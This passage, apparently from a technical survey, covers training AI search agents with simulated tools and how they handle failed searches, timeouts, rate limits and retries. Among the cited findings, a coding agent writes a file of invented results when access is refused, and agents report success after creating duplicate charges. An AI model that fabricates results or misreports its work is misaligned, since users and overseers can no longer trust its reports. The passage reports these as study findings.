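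These runs suggest that occasionally returning an empty list from a mock won't be enough to teach query refinement unless the query causes the empty result and the agent could find another query that returns documents. A small penalty per call would discourage the wasted searches, but it would teach the agent to give up sooner rather than write a better query.

### Training agents to notice a poor result

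Even when search results depend on a query's wording, an agent has to recognise that a search has failed before it can fix the query. *RE-Searcher* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to make this judgement explicitly.

They first measured how sensitive search results are to wording. They added a word to a query, deleted one or replaced one with a synonym, then compared the results before and after using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two texts have the same representation and lower as their meanings diverge. The similarity often fell below 0.6 after a one-word change.

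RE-Searcher makes the agent write a goal with each query. After reading the results, the agent has to state whether they meet the goal, and if they don't, it refines the query and searches again. The developers first fine-tuned the model on about 1,000 example transcripts and then trained it with GRPO. During GRPO, GPT-4o-mini checked each judgement, and every correct one added 0.1 to the reward.

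Without this bonus, the agent's judgements scored around 0.5, about what guessing would give, and with it they settled at a higher score. The bonus also raised accuracy from 0.414 to 0.476 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 0.411 to 0.480 on Bamboogle, two sets of questions that require several facts. Average accuracy across all the question sets rose only from 0.389 to 0.397. Part of the effect may come from extra searching, because each further search gives the agent another chance to earn 0.1.

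Fu and colleagues tested recovery most directly after training. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove, add or replace a word in the agent's first query, then measured how many questions went from a correct answer to a wrong one. They report that this loss was 8.57% lower for RE-Searcher than for Search-R1 with a model of the same size. Even their 3-billion-parameter agent held up better than the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent.

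This suggests that a responsive search engine isn't enough, because Search-R1 also trains with one. But it doesn't show how much each part of RE-Searcher contributes, since the two methods differ in their instructions, example transcripts and rewards. The same test could show what agents learn from the *ZeroSearch* simulator. A researcher would train one agent with the original simulator and another with a version that selects "useful" or "noisy" based on the quality of the query, then damage both agents' first queries.

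In *WEBSEER*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter agent with Google searches restricted to Wikipedia. Their example transcripts include wrong answers that the model later corrected. During reinforcement learning, the agent could submit an answer, read its F1 score, and continue searching if the score was too low. Each further submission reduced the reward it could earn.

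Allowing repeated submissions during training seems to have helped. Without them, accuracy fell from 70.90% to 67.27% on HotpotQA, another set of questions that require several facts, and from 78.91% to 75.98% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. All the agents could submit only one answer in the test, so the benefit didn't depend on extra attempts at that stage. In production, however, agents don't receive scores for their answers. The feedback gives an agent practice at continuing after it learns that it was wrong, while RE-Searcher has it practice noticing this from the search results.

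WebSeer's results also show why the number of searches is a poor measure of refinement. Fine-tuning on the example transcripts increased the 14-billion-parameter model's average on HotpotQA from 3.57 to 13.43 tool calls, and accuracy rose by 5.86 points. The 7-billion-parameter model's average rose from 2.95 to 9.23 calls, but its accuracy fell by 5.86 points. The paper doesn't report how often the additional searches were improved versions of earlier ones.

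### How trained agents change their queries

Other researchers have classified the queries that trained agents write. Their studies show which habits the agents have and which of those habits are associated with success, but they don't compare search substitutes.

Even agents built for searching often write poor queries. *QREF* (2026) examined 1,992 batches of queries from the search agent WebSailor, where a batch is the set of queries sent at one time. About 47% of batches contained at least one failure, such as queries that were too vague or nearly duplicated each other. At least one ineffective batch appeared in 86.3% of complete attempts. Vagueness and redundancy often occurred together, with a correlation of 0.537.

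Search agents that repeat queries tend to do worse. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares consecutive queries by Jaccard overlap, the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both. An overlap of at least 0.85 counts as a repeat, and one below 0.25 counts as a pivot to a new angle. Across the agents tested, the correlation between repeat rate and accuracy was −0.83. However, one agent repeated queries because it sent them as a list and the search tool accepted only plain text.

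Changing the query a lot doesn't guarantee success either. In the same comparison, gpt-oss-120b used the most search turns and pivoted on nearly half its moves, yet it was the least likely to turn that effort into the right documents. Word overlap is also a poor measure of whether a change was useful. If the research assistant replaces "Port Ellery lighthouse designer" with "Port Ellery lighthouse engineer", the two queries share three of their five distinct words, an overlap of 0.6. That counts as a modest adjustment, but Fu and colleagues' measurements suggest it could bring back very different pages.

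*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) examined how often agents and people recovered when their first query missed the document containing the answer. The best agents recovered about 93% of the time, roughly as often as people, while weaker models rarely recovered. However, people needed to recover on only 118 questions, compared with 250 to 380 for most agents. Systems that made larger changes to their queries were also more accurate, but this may only be because more capable models both change their queries more and answer more accurately.

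Successful refinement can take more than one step. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), which covers more than 14 million real search requests, found that when agents broadened a query, their next query was narrower nearly half the time. The research assistant might search for "Port Ellery history", find a mention of harbour works in 1871, and then search for the engineer of those works. To make this worth learning, a substitute has to return results for the broad query that help the agent write the narrower one. If it returns only the final answer or irrelevant text, the agent never practises using one search's results to write the next query.

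The remaining question is whether agents reword queries differently depending on the quality of the results. Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *A Picture of Agentic Search*, recorded the queries of two Search-R1 agents and a related agent, AutoRefine, on up to about 205,000 questions. They classified each query by whether it added words to the previous one, removed words, repeated it, returned to an earlier query or changed it in some other way. Then they compared BM25 alone with BM25 plus a second model that improves the ranking of its results.

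Agents changed their queries in nearly the same way with the weaker and stronger engines. They added or removed a few words mainly in the early steps, and later tended to alternate between a substantially different query and one they had already tried. They returned to old queries less often on HotpotQA, which resembles their training questions, than on unfamiliar questions. Pezzuti and colleagues suggest that the rewriting strategies agents learn may generalise poorly, and that agents fall back on old queries when those strategies fail.

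Their counts show that the quality of the search engine affects how much agents search, although they conclude that it doesn't alter search behaviour. The 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent made about 21,700 searches on the HotpotQA questions with BM25 alone and 18,400 with the improved ranking. On questions from MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries, it made 245,000 and 192,300. That is 18% and 27% more searches with the weaker engine, while the agent's mix of rewording moves stayed about the same. This fits an agent that has learned to try again after a poor result but not to choose a different kind of rewording, although averages over thousands of questions could hide adjustments on individual ones.

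## Training on live search compared with local and synthetic collections

A search program that runs over a fixed collection of documents returns better results for better queries, but the collection is still much simpler than the live web, where pages can be missing, contradict each other or fail to load. Several groups have trained agents on local collections and then tested them on the live web. These agents usually performed nearly as well as agents trained on live search, and some performed better. But the tests measured how often agents found the right answer and didn't examine what they did when a tool failed.

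### The case for training on the open web

*DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on a fixed collection wrongly assumes the collection contains every answer. On the web, an answer may be missing, outdated or spread across several sites, and the agent has to search through a lot of irrelevant text. The paper calls training in real web environments "a fundamental requirement" for robust research agents.

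They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 80,000 questions, after removing any question that the untrained model could answer from memory in ten attempts. The agent searched the live web and chose which pages to open, and a separate model extracted the relevant parts. The table compares this agent with two that other groups trained on local collections. The scores are percentages of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct.

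| Agent | Search in training | Search in the test | HotpotQA | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Local Wikipedia | Local Wikipedia | 63.0 | 57.6 |
| R1-Searcher | Local collection | Web | 53.1 | 65.6 |
| DeepResearcher | Live web | Live web | 64.3 | 72.8 |

DeepResearcher scored highest on all seven question sets. Its lead over the best locally trained agent ranged from 0.8 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA to 7.2 on Bamboogle.

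The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of live training, because the agents also differed in their training questions and tools. Bamboogle includes questions that can't be answered from Wikipedia. Search-R1 could search only Wikipedia during the test, and according to Zheng and colleagues, R1-Searcher restricts every query to English Wikipedia. Some of the 7.2 points may therefore come from access to more sources during the test.

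Live training also exposed the agent to only some of the failures that occurred. The system could send thousands of requests at once, and websites often blocked it or returned irrelevant text. The developers wrote software that automatically retried failed calls and reused the results of identical searches for up to seven days. When a retry worked, the agent received only the successful response, so it got little practice at deciding to retry.

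In published transcripts, the trained agent rewrites a query after a poor result, checks an answer it has already found, and declines to answer when it finds nothing suitable. These habits are useful, but the transcripts can't show whether the model had them before training.

### An invented web with a working search engine

Zhang and colleagues' SearchGym environment uses invented people, cities, companies and other entities. A program links them through facts, such as which country a city is in, and a language model writes an encyclopedia-style page for each one. The questions follow chains of 1 to 12 links. To answer one of them, the agent must get from a person to a city, then to a country, and finally to that country's language. The agent can't have memorised the answers, because none of these entities exist. Generating the pages and about 41,000 questions cost $50.

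The agent has two actions. Searching returns short extracts with page addresses, and opening an address returns the full page. The agent must therefore judge from an extract whether a page is worth reading.

Before writing questions, the developers check that the agent can find the pages it needs. They generate 15 search queries for each link and keep the link only if at least 5 of the queries return the target page among the top results.

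This filter still leaves a reason to rewrite queries. Suppose exactly 5 of the 15 queries work for some link, and the agent picks its queries from the same 15. One query finds the page 33% of the time. The chance that at least one of three different queries finds it is

1 − (10/15 × 9/14 × 8/13) = 0.736

If the agent repeats one query three times and the engine returns the same results each time, its chance of success stays at 33%. For links that barely pass the filter, rewriting the query more than doubles the success rate. Links for which all 15 queries work give the agent much less practice at rewriting.

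The filter also removes the hardest searches, because the agent never has to look for a page that only 2 of the 15 queries find. Every question has an answer in the collection, so the agent never has to conclude that the answer is missing or try another source. The search engine tolerates spelling mistakes and responds in under 50 milliseconds.

The agent may also not learn to check a second source. The developers have a language model write every page from a single set of facts and tell it not to add conflicting details. If the model complies, a second page can't expose an error in the first, so checking it uses up a turn without improving the answer.

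### Correcting answers without making searches easy

Zhang and colleagues designed SearchGym mainly to fix wrong rewards, not to make searching easier. They used a language model to audit Search-R1's training questions, and it flagged 20.64% as defective. The largest group, 12.75% of all questions, had answers that change over time. Another 4.71% were unclear, 2.82% had factual errors and 0.36% mixed languages. For a question about the name of the monkey in *The Lion King*, the reference answer is "Kwaheri" instead of "Rafiki".

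A wrong reference answer can cause training to discourage good searching. For example, the reference for the lighthouse question might give 1874 as the opening year when the correct year is 1871. A research assistant that rewrites a poor query, finds the right page and answers 1871 would then lose reward, and training would make every action in that rollout less likely, including the rewrite. If the reference were corrected to 1871, the same actions would be rewarded, even with identical search results.

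A fixed mock that returns 1871 for every query also produces correct rewards, but it removes the need to search well. Developers can make searches difficult and still keep rewards accurate.

The audit probably overstates how many rewards were wrong. It flagged a question about India's economic rank because the reference answer, seventh, is no longer correct. But Search-R1 trains on a copy of Wikipedia from 2018, which may well give the old answer. If so, an agent that reported what it found there would still earn the reward.

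Missing documents can corrupt rewards too. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, 2026) checked 9,000 training questions against the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia and found that it lacked documents needed to support the answers to 3,321 of them.

Unanswerable questions might seem harmless, because a group of rollouts that all fail gives GRPO nothing to learn from. But when the researchers trained a model with Search-R1's method, it often answered these questions anyway, probably from memory:

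- For 1,624 questions, every rollout failed, so there was no learning signal.
- For 831 questions, every rollout succeeded, which also gave no signal.
- For 866 questions, some rollouts succeeded and others failed, so training reinforced whatever the successful ones had done.

When the collection lacks the documents needed to answer a question, training may reward a lucky guess and penalise a careful search that found nothing. Zhao and colleagues found that adding the missing documents raised average scores by 2 to 6 points, depending on the training method. When they instead removed the unanswerable questions from training, the original and completed collections gave nearly the same results, differing by 0.22 to 1.03 points.

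This supports SearchGym's decision to make every question answerable, at least when the reward depends only on matching a reference answer. Searches with no answer could still be useful in training if the reward gave credit for recognising them.

### SearchGym agents on the live web

Zhang and colleagues compared their 7-billion-parameter agent with two versions of ASearcher, one trained on live search and one on a local collection. They tested all three on GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch, two sets of difficult research questions, with Google as the search tool. A question counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded.

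| Agent | Main search environment in training | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch | Average searches | Average pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher, local | Local collection | 26.21 | 43.00 | 7.03 | 0.03 |
| ASearcher, web | Live web | 38.83 | 32.00 | 5.92 | 0.07 |
| SearchGym | Invented collection | 42.72 | 49.00 | 3.71 | 0.90 |

The SearchGym agent beat the web-trained agent by 3.89 points on GAIA and 17.00 points on xbench-DeepSearch. The GAIA test had 103 questions, so its lead there was only four questions. The lead on xbench-DeepSearch is harder to attribute to chance.

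The agent also made 37% fewer searches than the web-trained ASearcher. It opened more pages, though, so it made only about 23% fewer tool calls in total.

These results show that an agent can do well on the live web without using it in training, but not that invented pages are better training material than real ones. The researchers used the published versions of ASearcher, which were trained on different questions. They also trained their own agent for 200 more steps on real questions with a local copy of Wikipedia, to get it used to real documents, and some of its success may come from that stage.

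The version of ASearcher trained on live web search scored 12.62 points higher on GAIA than the version trained on a local collection, but 11.00 points lower on xbench-DeepSearch. The local version's better result on xbench-DeepSearch suggests that training on live search isn't essential for this kind of work.

A further experiment suggests that the actions available to the agent during training matter. The researchers trained a version in which every search automatically returned the full text of the pages, so the agent never had to choose what to open. It scored 35.92 on GAIA instead of 42.72. They attribute the drop to the agent not practicing how to judge which sources deserve a closer look.

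### Changing only the search engine

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *ProMMSearchAgent*. They trained two agents to answer questions about images, with identical settings except for the text search tool. One used a local copy of Wikipedia from 2025, and the other used Google. The researchers tested both agents on five question sets after one pass over the training questions.

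The locally trained agent averaged 48.83%, 1.88 points less than the live-trained agent, so it kept just over 96% of that agent's performance. Local training also cut the time spent on tool calls from about 6,018 seconds to 457, a reported speedup of 13.1 times. The whole training run would have sped up by less, because that figure covers only tool calls.

This is good evidence that local text search can replace most of what live search contributes to accuracy. However, training lasted only one pass, and a longer run could widen or close the gap. Both agents also used the same saved results for image search, so the experiment doesn't test whether a local substitute for that tool would work.

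The researchers credit much of the transfer to an extra reward for deciding correctly whether to search. Before training, they let the model attempt each question eight times without tools. If all eight attempts failed, the agent later earned the extra reward for using a tool on that question, even if the local collection didn't contain the answer. If any attempt succeeded, it earned the reward for answering without tools.

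However, their results suggest that local training transferred about as well without this reward. The reward made the locally trained agent more selective about using tools, and without it the agent used one on nearly every question. But its average accuracy across the five sets was 52.6% without the reward and 52.8% with it.

Yan and colleagues also took 246 cases in which the trained agent had searched for text, and ran the same queries on Google and the local collection. The agent answered 64.1% correctly with Google's results and 56.1% with the local ones. By the earlier definition, the sim-to-real gap is −8 points, since the agent did better with the real tool. This shows that its queries weren't tailored to the local engine. But because the queries were fixed, it doesn't show whether the agent would adapt its next query to what Google returned.

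### Questions that require several searches

The training questions also affect how well training on a local collection transfers to live search. In *SAGE*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the 2018 copy of Wikipedia and tested them with Google without further training. A language model wrote the questions, and the same model tried to answer them by searching. If a question was wrong or took too few searches, the model revised it using a record of the attempt.

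The 7-billion-parameter agent trained on these questions scored 24.0% on GAIA, compared with 15.6% for an agent trained on MuSiQue, an existing set of questions that require several facts. The benefit was much smaller on harder tests. The agent trained on the new questions scored 2.6% on BrowseComp, compared with 2.1% for the MuSiQue agent, and did slightly worse on search questions from Humanity's Last Exam, at 7.0% compared with 8.0%.

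The results suggest that two agents can train with the same search engine and get quite different amounts of useful practice from it. They don't show whether training on live search would have worked better, because all of these agents trained on Wikipedia.

Developers can easily overestimate how much searching a question requires. Xu and colleagues examined questions that turned out easier than planned. In 35% of them, one document contained several of the necessary facts, and in 21%, a single query returned several documents that the question writer had expected the agent to find separately. For example, if the page about the Port Ellery lighthouse also contains a biography of its engineer, a question meant to require two searches needs only one. An agent trained on many such questions could develop a shallow policy even with a realistic search engine.

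Harder questions weren't always better for training. A third round of revisions made the questions harder, but the agent trained on them averaged 34.1% on the researchers' own test questions, compared with 38.1% for the agent trained on questions revised twice.

Training on questions that require several searches doesn't guarantee better queries either. Zhao and colleagues took search histories from trained agents and asked the untrained model to write the next query from the same point. They compared the share of necessary documents that each model's queries found. The Search-R1 agent's queries found 37.23%, compared with 41.73% for the untrained model's. Two of the other three training methods also lowered this share, but GiGPO raised it from 40.00% to 49.58%.

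The Search-R1 agent became better at finding new material. Of the documents it retrieved, 4.20% had appeared in earlier steps, compared with 7.87% for the untrained model. This is consistent with the agent having learned to try different directions but not to write more precise queries. The untrained model had explicit instructions to write a search query, which may have helped it. Even so, higher accuracy after training doesn't prove that the agent has learned to refine its queries better.

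### How a substitute shapes search habits

Agents adapt to small details of the search engine they train with. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained one agent with a simulated search engine and another with a live one. Both agents reduced their searches from about 5 per attempt to 3.5. However, the agent trained with the simulated engine went from opening 2.5 pages per attempt to 4.0, while the other dropped to 1.5.

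The developers left details out of the simulated extracts so that the agent would have to open pages to find them, whereas live extracts often contained enough information to answer the question. The simulator-trained agent scored 50.3% on WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts, compared with 45.6% for the agent trained on live search. Here, making the simulator less convenient than the real tool seems to have encouraged a useful habit of opening pages.

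In *VideoResearchAgent*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) used a local library of 43,751 videos to train an agent to find and watch videos online. They warn that a fixed local search engine returns cleaner and more predictable results than the web, so an agent trained with one can learn to trust the top result without checking it.

To prevent this, they reordered the results, added irrelevant videos, altered the descriptions and sometimes removed relevant videos. They report that training with these altered results improved live-web performance more than training with unchanged results. Reinforcement learning with the altered results raised live-web accuracy from 36.67% to 40.48%.

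However, the software chooses new alterations for every search, so an agent that repeats a query may get a better result by luck, as with the random mock. A better query still improves the set of videos the software starts with.

### What the local collections kept

The substitutes that transferred well required several steps for many questions, ranked results imperfectly and returned different documents for different queries. SearchGym also let agents choose which pages to open. Agents trained on these substitutes could fail by searching badly, and the reward reflected those failures.

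The live-web tests didn't measure how agents handled outages, exhausted quotas or stale pages. Agents may have run into some of these problems by chance, but an accuracy score doesn't show how often they did or whether they recovered. An agent that gives up after every timeout could still score well if timeouts were rare or the testing software automatically retried the failed requests.

A research assistant trained in SearchGym would probably know to reword the query "Ellery light" and to open a page when the extract lacks a date. But it would have had no practice with a main search that stops responding, or with an old page that names the wrong engineer.

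## Timeouts, rate limits and the decision to retry

When a call times out, the research assistant has less information than when a search returns poor results. It gets one line of text, which doesn't show whether to wait, repeat the call, change it or give up on the tool. Other errors need different responses, and an agent can learn the differences in training only if the mock behaves differently after each kind of error.

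### What a timeout leaves unknown

Suppose the assistant searches for "Port Ellery lighthouse engineer". The surrounding software sends the request and starts a timer. If nothing comes back within, say, ten seconds, the software stops waiting and gives the assistant an error message such as "Request timed out". The assistant gets the same message whether the request never reached the search service, the service is still working on it, or the response got lost on the way back.

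This uncertainty does little harm for a search, because repeating a search changes nothing. But the assistant also doesn't know whether the failure is transient, and may clear on a retry, or persistent, and will last for the whole task.

An agent whose search call times out can retry at once, which works if a single message got lost, or wait first, which helps if the service is overloaded. It can also change the request, for example by asking for fewer results, in case the original took too long to process. Or it can switch to the slower archive search, which may work when the main search doesn't.

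### Why other errors need other responses

Web services usually report errors with a numbered code. The table covers the main ones, most of them taken from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), which tested agents on six simulated services with injected faults.

| Error | Sample message | Did the request run? | Sensible next step for a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | "Request timed out" | Unknown | Repeat, waiting longer each time |
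| Rate limit (429) | "Too many requests, retry after 30 seconds" | No | Wait 30 seconds, then send the same call |
| Overload (503) | "Service unavailable, try later" | No | Wait and repeat, but move on if the error persists |
| Server error (500) | "Internal server error" | Unknown | Repeat once or twice, then move on |
| Malformed request (400) | "Unknown field 'q', use 'query'" | No | Correct the field and resend at once |
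| Refused access (403) | "A token is required" | No | Use another source or tell the user |

An immediate retry fails after both a rate limit and a malformed request, but waiting fixes only the rate limit. If the error states a waiting time, the assistant knows when the main search will work again and only has to decide whether the answer is worth a 30-second wait. It could also search the archive in the meantime, since that takes about as long.

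Refused access is the clearest reason to stop retrying. In a test from *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a customer asked for the status of an order. The agent, running Grok 4.6, requested a PIN it didn't need and tried 18 times to authenticate the customer with it. Each attempt returned a 403 error, and the task reached its 600-second limit. During the loop, the agent looked up the order and saw the status "Delivered", but it never told the customer. The analysis also lists "simulator credential drift" among the causes, so the simulator contributed to the failure.

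Error codes can also mislead. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of commercial services, found one vendor that reports rate limits with code 400, which normally indicates a malformed request. The study distinguished the two by repeating every failed call, since a malformed request would keep failing after a rate limit had cleared. An agent that repeats a call once after an unexplained 400 may therefore be acting sensibly.

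### Making waiting a real choice

Many mock tools respond instantly, and if they simulate failures at all, the next call often succeeds. An agent trained on them has no reason to wait before retrying.

Suppose the main search goes down, and its recovery time is exponentially distributed with a mean of 60 seconds. The probability that it works again after *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−t/60). The assistant can retry its call twice. An impatient policy retries after 1 and 2 seconds, and a patient one after 30 and 90 seconds. The table shows how often each policy gets a response, depending on how the failure clears.

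| How the failure clears | Impatient policy | Patient policy |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the next call | 1 | 1 |
| With a 50% chance on each call | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| With time, after 60 seconds on average | 0.03 | 0.78 |

Waiting doesn't help with the first two kinds of failure, so even a tiny penalty for elapsed time makes the impatient policy better. If production failures clear with time, an agent that learned this policy would recover from about 3% of them.

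A mock needs failures that clear with time, and it also has to show the agent how much time has passed, for example with a timestamp on every response. Otherwise the agent can't tell how much of its wait remains or whether a deadline is close. Waiting also has to be penalized, through a deadline or a lower reward, or the best policy is to wait an hour after every error. With 60 seconds left, the assistant can wait 30 seconds and repeat its search, which works 39% of the time, and still have just enough time to use the archive if the search fails. If it waits any longer, it won't have time for the archive.

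Li's simulated services run on a virtual clock, so waiting doesn't have to slow down training. The agent has a tool for waiting that moves the clock forward. It can also ask for help from a simulated human operator, who answers after 15 simulated minutes.

Robotics researchers use a similar method, called delay-aware control, to train controllers on a model of the real machine's delays. Liu and colleagues recommend borrowing such methods for language-model agents, which they say typically learn to be accurate and ignore how long their actions take.

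### What agents do after an error

Agents seldom send exactly the same failed call over and over. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated services such as a file system and a travel booking site. Most of the 1,920 trials included one fault, either a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a silent error. Other researchers call this benchmark Loud/Quiet.

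After a timeout, agents called the same tool three or more times in a row in 21.4% of trials, but with identical arguments in only 1.1%. Across all four faults, these rates ranged from 12.5% to 22.2% and from 0.8% to 1.8%, respectively. Changing the arguments makes sense when a parameter has been renamed, but usually not after a timeout. However, Kraishan doesn't report how often agents call one tool three times in a row when nothing has failed, so some of these calls may have been the next steps of the task.

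The agents treated the response as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, 58.8% of trials with a silent error, and 26.8% of cases where the call had worked.

Timeouts barely affected the outcome. An attempt with a timeout ended in the same state as a separate attempt without faults 59.6% of the time, compared with 63.3% for two attempts without faults. The difference was small partly because each fault occurred once and later calls worked normally. This setup is a reasonable way to test whether agents notice errors, but as a training environment it would reward repeating every call immediately.

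How often agents retry also depends on the software framework that runs them. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) injected failures into agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for this. Right after a failure, agents called a different tool in 57% of cases, called the same one again in 21%, and finished without another call in 22%. Agents in one of the three frameworks made far more calls than those in the others and account for most of the switching. Agents in the other two tended to finish without another call.

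### The same error delivered differently

The position of an error message in the conversation can matter as much as its content. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave models 60 scenarios with read-only tools, such as one for flight status. In each scenario, a call had just failed with a temporary error, an error the model could fix, or a permanent error. The correct next step was, respectively, to repeat the call, correct it, or stop and tell the user.

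The researchers either left the error in the tool's response or removed the failed call and described it in a note at the end of the user's message. They also varied whether they added a sentence of guidance, which for temporary errors was "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed."

The table gives the share of correct next steps for two of the models.

| Model and error | Tool response | Tool response, guidance | User message | User message, guidance |
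|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, temporary | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, permanent | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, temporary | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, permanent | 2% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

When errors arrived the usual way, in the tool's response and without guidance, Qwen3-8B almost never responded correctly unless the right action was to stop, and Llama-3.1-8B almost never did unless the right action was to call the tool again. A mock that produces only temporary errors would therefore make Llama-3.1-8B appear to handle errors almost perfectly. Only a mock that includes permanent errors would show that it almost never stops when it should.

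Stronger wording didn't help the Llama model. Even when the note told it not to call any tool again, it still called one in all 60 scenarios. When the note came in a new user message after the failed exchange, the model stopped in 59 of 60.

They then tested 13 models with a version that kept the failed call in the conversation and added the note in a new user message. Compared with removing the call, this raised the share of correct next steps by 3.9 percentage points for the smaller models and 5.3 for the larger ones. Nearly all of the gain came from two Llama models. They also injected errors into recorded sessions of a coding agent, where the new version raised the share by 34.4 points over ordinary delivery for each of the two models tested.

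For a more practical test, Woo and colleagues built the notes into software that had to recognise errors by itself. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with injected tool failures, success after explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. The software recognised only 29.8% of the errors well enough to give correct guidance. On Loud/Quiet, it made no measurable difference.

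In the most striking case, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the notes, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without them, it did so in only 7 and wrote a file of invented results in 5. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only six tasks, each run with two models.

These improvements required no training on recovery examples. But the guidance states what to do, so the scores mostly measure whether the model follows advice, not whether it can diagnose an error. Mocks used in training should put errors in the same place and format as the real tool does. A low retry rate also doesn't prove that a model has lost the ability to retry, since Qwen3-8B went from 0% to 100% when the note moved, even without guidance.

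### When a timed-out call may have worked

Repeating a timed-out search is harmless, but repeating a timed-out purchase may not be. Suppose the assistant orders a paid scan of an old harbour report from the archive, and the request times out. It will pay twice if it repeats an order that went through, and get no scan if it moves on from one that didn't. It should check its list of orders before deciding whether to retry.

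A mock that never completes a timed-out request hides the need to check whether an order went through before repeating it. With a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.02 per call, an assistant that repeats the order at once makes two calls and scores 0.96. One that checks the list of orders first makes three calls and scores 0.94, so training favours skipping the check. If half of the timed-out orders in production have gone through, and a duplicate order counts as a failure, repeating at once scores 0.46 on average and checking first scores 0.95.

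A mock that always completes the order despite returning an error would teach the agent the opposite mistake, never retrying. The agent needs to see both cases where the order went through and cases where it didn't, with the same error message. Li built pairs of such cases and checked that nothing revealed the outcome. Agents took the same first step in 87% of pairs, compared with 82% when they faced an identical case twice.

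The reward also has to count duplicates. A research assistant that buys two scans can still answer the question correctly, so a reward based only on the final answer would not penalize the mistake. Li's grader checks a record of every completed action and counts a double charge even if the agent refunds it later. The agent's own report is a poor substitute for this record, because in 90% of the attempts that produced a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

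Checking whether an action went through before retrying it prevents duplicates only if the result is already visible. When an action had gone through but its confirmation got lost, the six strongest models in Li's tests duplicated it in 0.5% of attempts, because they nearly always checked first. When the action took 90 seconds to go through, the same models duplicated it in 56% of attempts. They checked, found nothing and repeated the call while the original was still in progress.

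Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem if there is no known limit on how long a request may take. A failed request and a slow one look identical until the slow one finishes. Any policy that is sure to repeat a failed request within some period will therefore also repeat a slow one that takes longer.

Waiting helps when the delay has a short, known limit. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited 120 seconds before checking produced the right result, with no duplicates, in 99% of attempts. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours, software that waited an hour did so in only 84%.

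An idempotency key is a better solution. The agent or its software attaches a unique identifier to the request, and the server stores it. If another request has the same key, the server returns the original result instead of acting again, so the agent can safely repeat a request without knowing what happened to the first one. When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, agents used them in 98% of attempts with a fault, and duplicates from delayed requests fell from 61% to 9%. None of the 432 repeats that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they repeated it.

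Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) explain in *RetryBench* that a key protects only the same request with the same content, and only for as long as the server keeps the key, which is 24 hours in their tests. They also found that the wording of a prompt can lead some models to choose the wrong key. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated a request with the correct key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt also listed an invalid key as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models used the correct key every time.

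If production tools accept idempotency keys, the mock has to enforce the same rules for them. An agent gains nothing from using a key if the mock ignores it and never creates duplicates.

### Retries in the surrounding software

A model doesn't need to learn every kind of retry. AWS's guide *Retry behavior* says that Amazon's client libraries already repeat failed requests by default. They wait longer after each failure and vary the wait at random, so that many clients don't all retry at once. Ordinary code can also follow an instruction to wait 30 seconds, without using any of the model's output.

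The software should retry automatically only when repeating a call is harmless. That covers searches and other read-only calls, requests with an idempotency key, and requests that returned an error showing they never ran. Li tested a careful and a careless version of such software with four models. The careful version repeated only calls that had failed because of rate limits or overload, and the share of attempts with the right result and no duplicates changed by no more than one point for every model. The careless version also repeated calls that had failed with timeouts or other server errors. The average share then fell from 72% to 50%, because the software created duplicates before the model saw any error.

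The policy should make the decisions that depend on the task, because it is hard to write code that determines whether the archive is good enough for this question, whether a late answer is still useful, or how to correct a malformed request.

If the production software automatically retries failed tool calls, the training mock should too, because those retries change which failures reach the agent. Suppose 9% of calls fail briefly, with a 90% chance that each retry works, and another 1% fail because of an outage that lasts for the whole task. Without automatic retries, most failures the agent sees are brief, and repeating the call works 81% of the time. If the software first retries every failed call twice, only 0.09% of calls still fail for a brief reason, compared with 1% because of an outage, so repeating the call again works only about 7% of the time. An agent trained without automatic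 retries would learn to repeat calls when it should usually switch to another source, such as an archive.

Retries at different levels also multiply. If the software makes three attempts per call and the agent makes three calls, an overloaded service receives nine requests. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) suggests that lower layers retry at most once and leave further retries to the layers above.

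The messages from this layer also affect the agent's behavior. Li tested software that told the agent it would check for a completed action before allowing a repeat. With delayed requests, GPT-6 Sol then asked the human operator for help in 3% of attempts instead of 12%. Its duplicates rose from 50% to 71% because the software's check couldn't detect unfinished requests either. Developers can reproduce both the retries and the messages by sending the substitute's failures through the production retry code, with that code's timers set to the simulated clock.

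## Switching tools, doubting a result and stopping

An agent trained with a perfect mock never needs a fallback, which is another tool or source it can use when the first one can't do the job. It also never has to question a plausible result or tell the user that it can't finish the task. With real tools, the research assistant may have to do all three to handle a single question. The main search may be down, the archive may return a report with the wrong date, and the engineer's name may not be in either one.

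### What a fallback is worth

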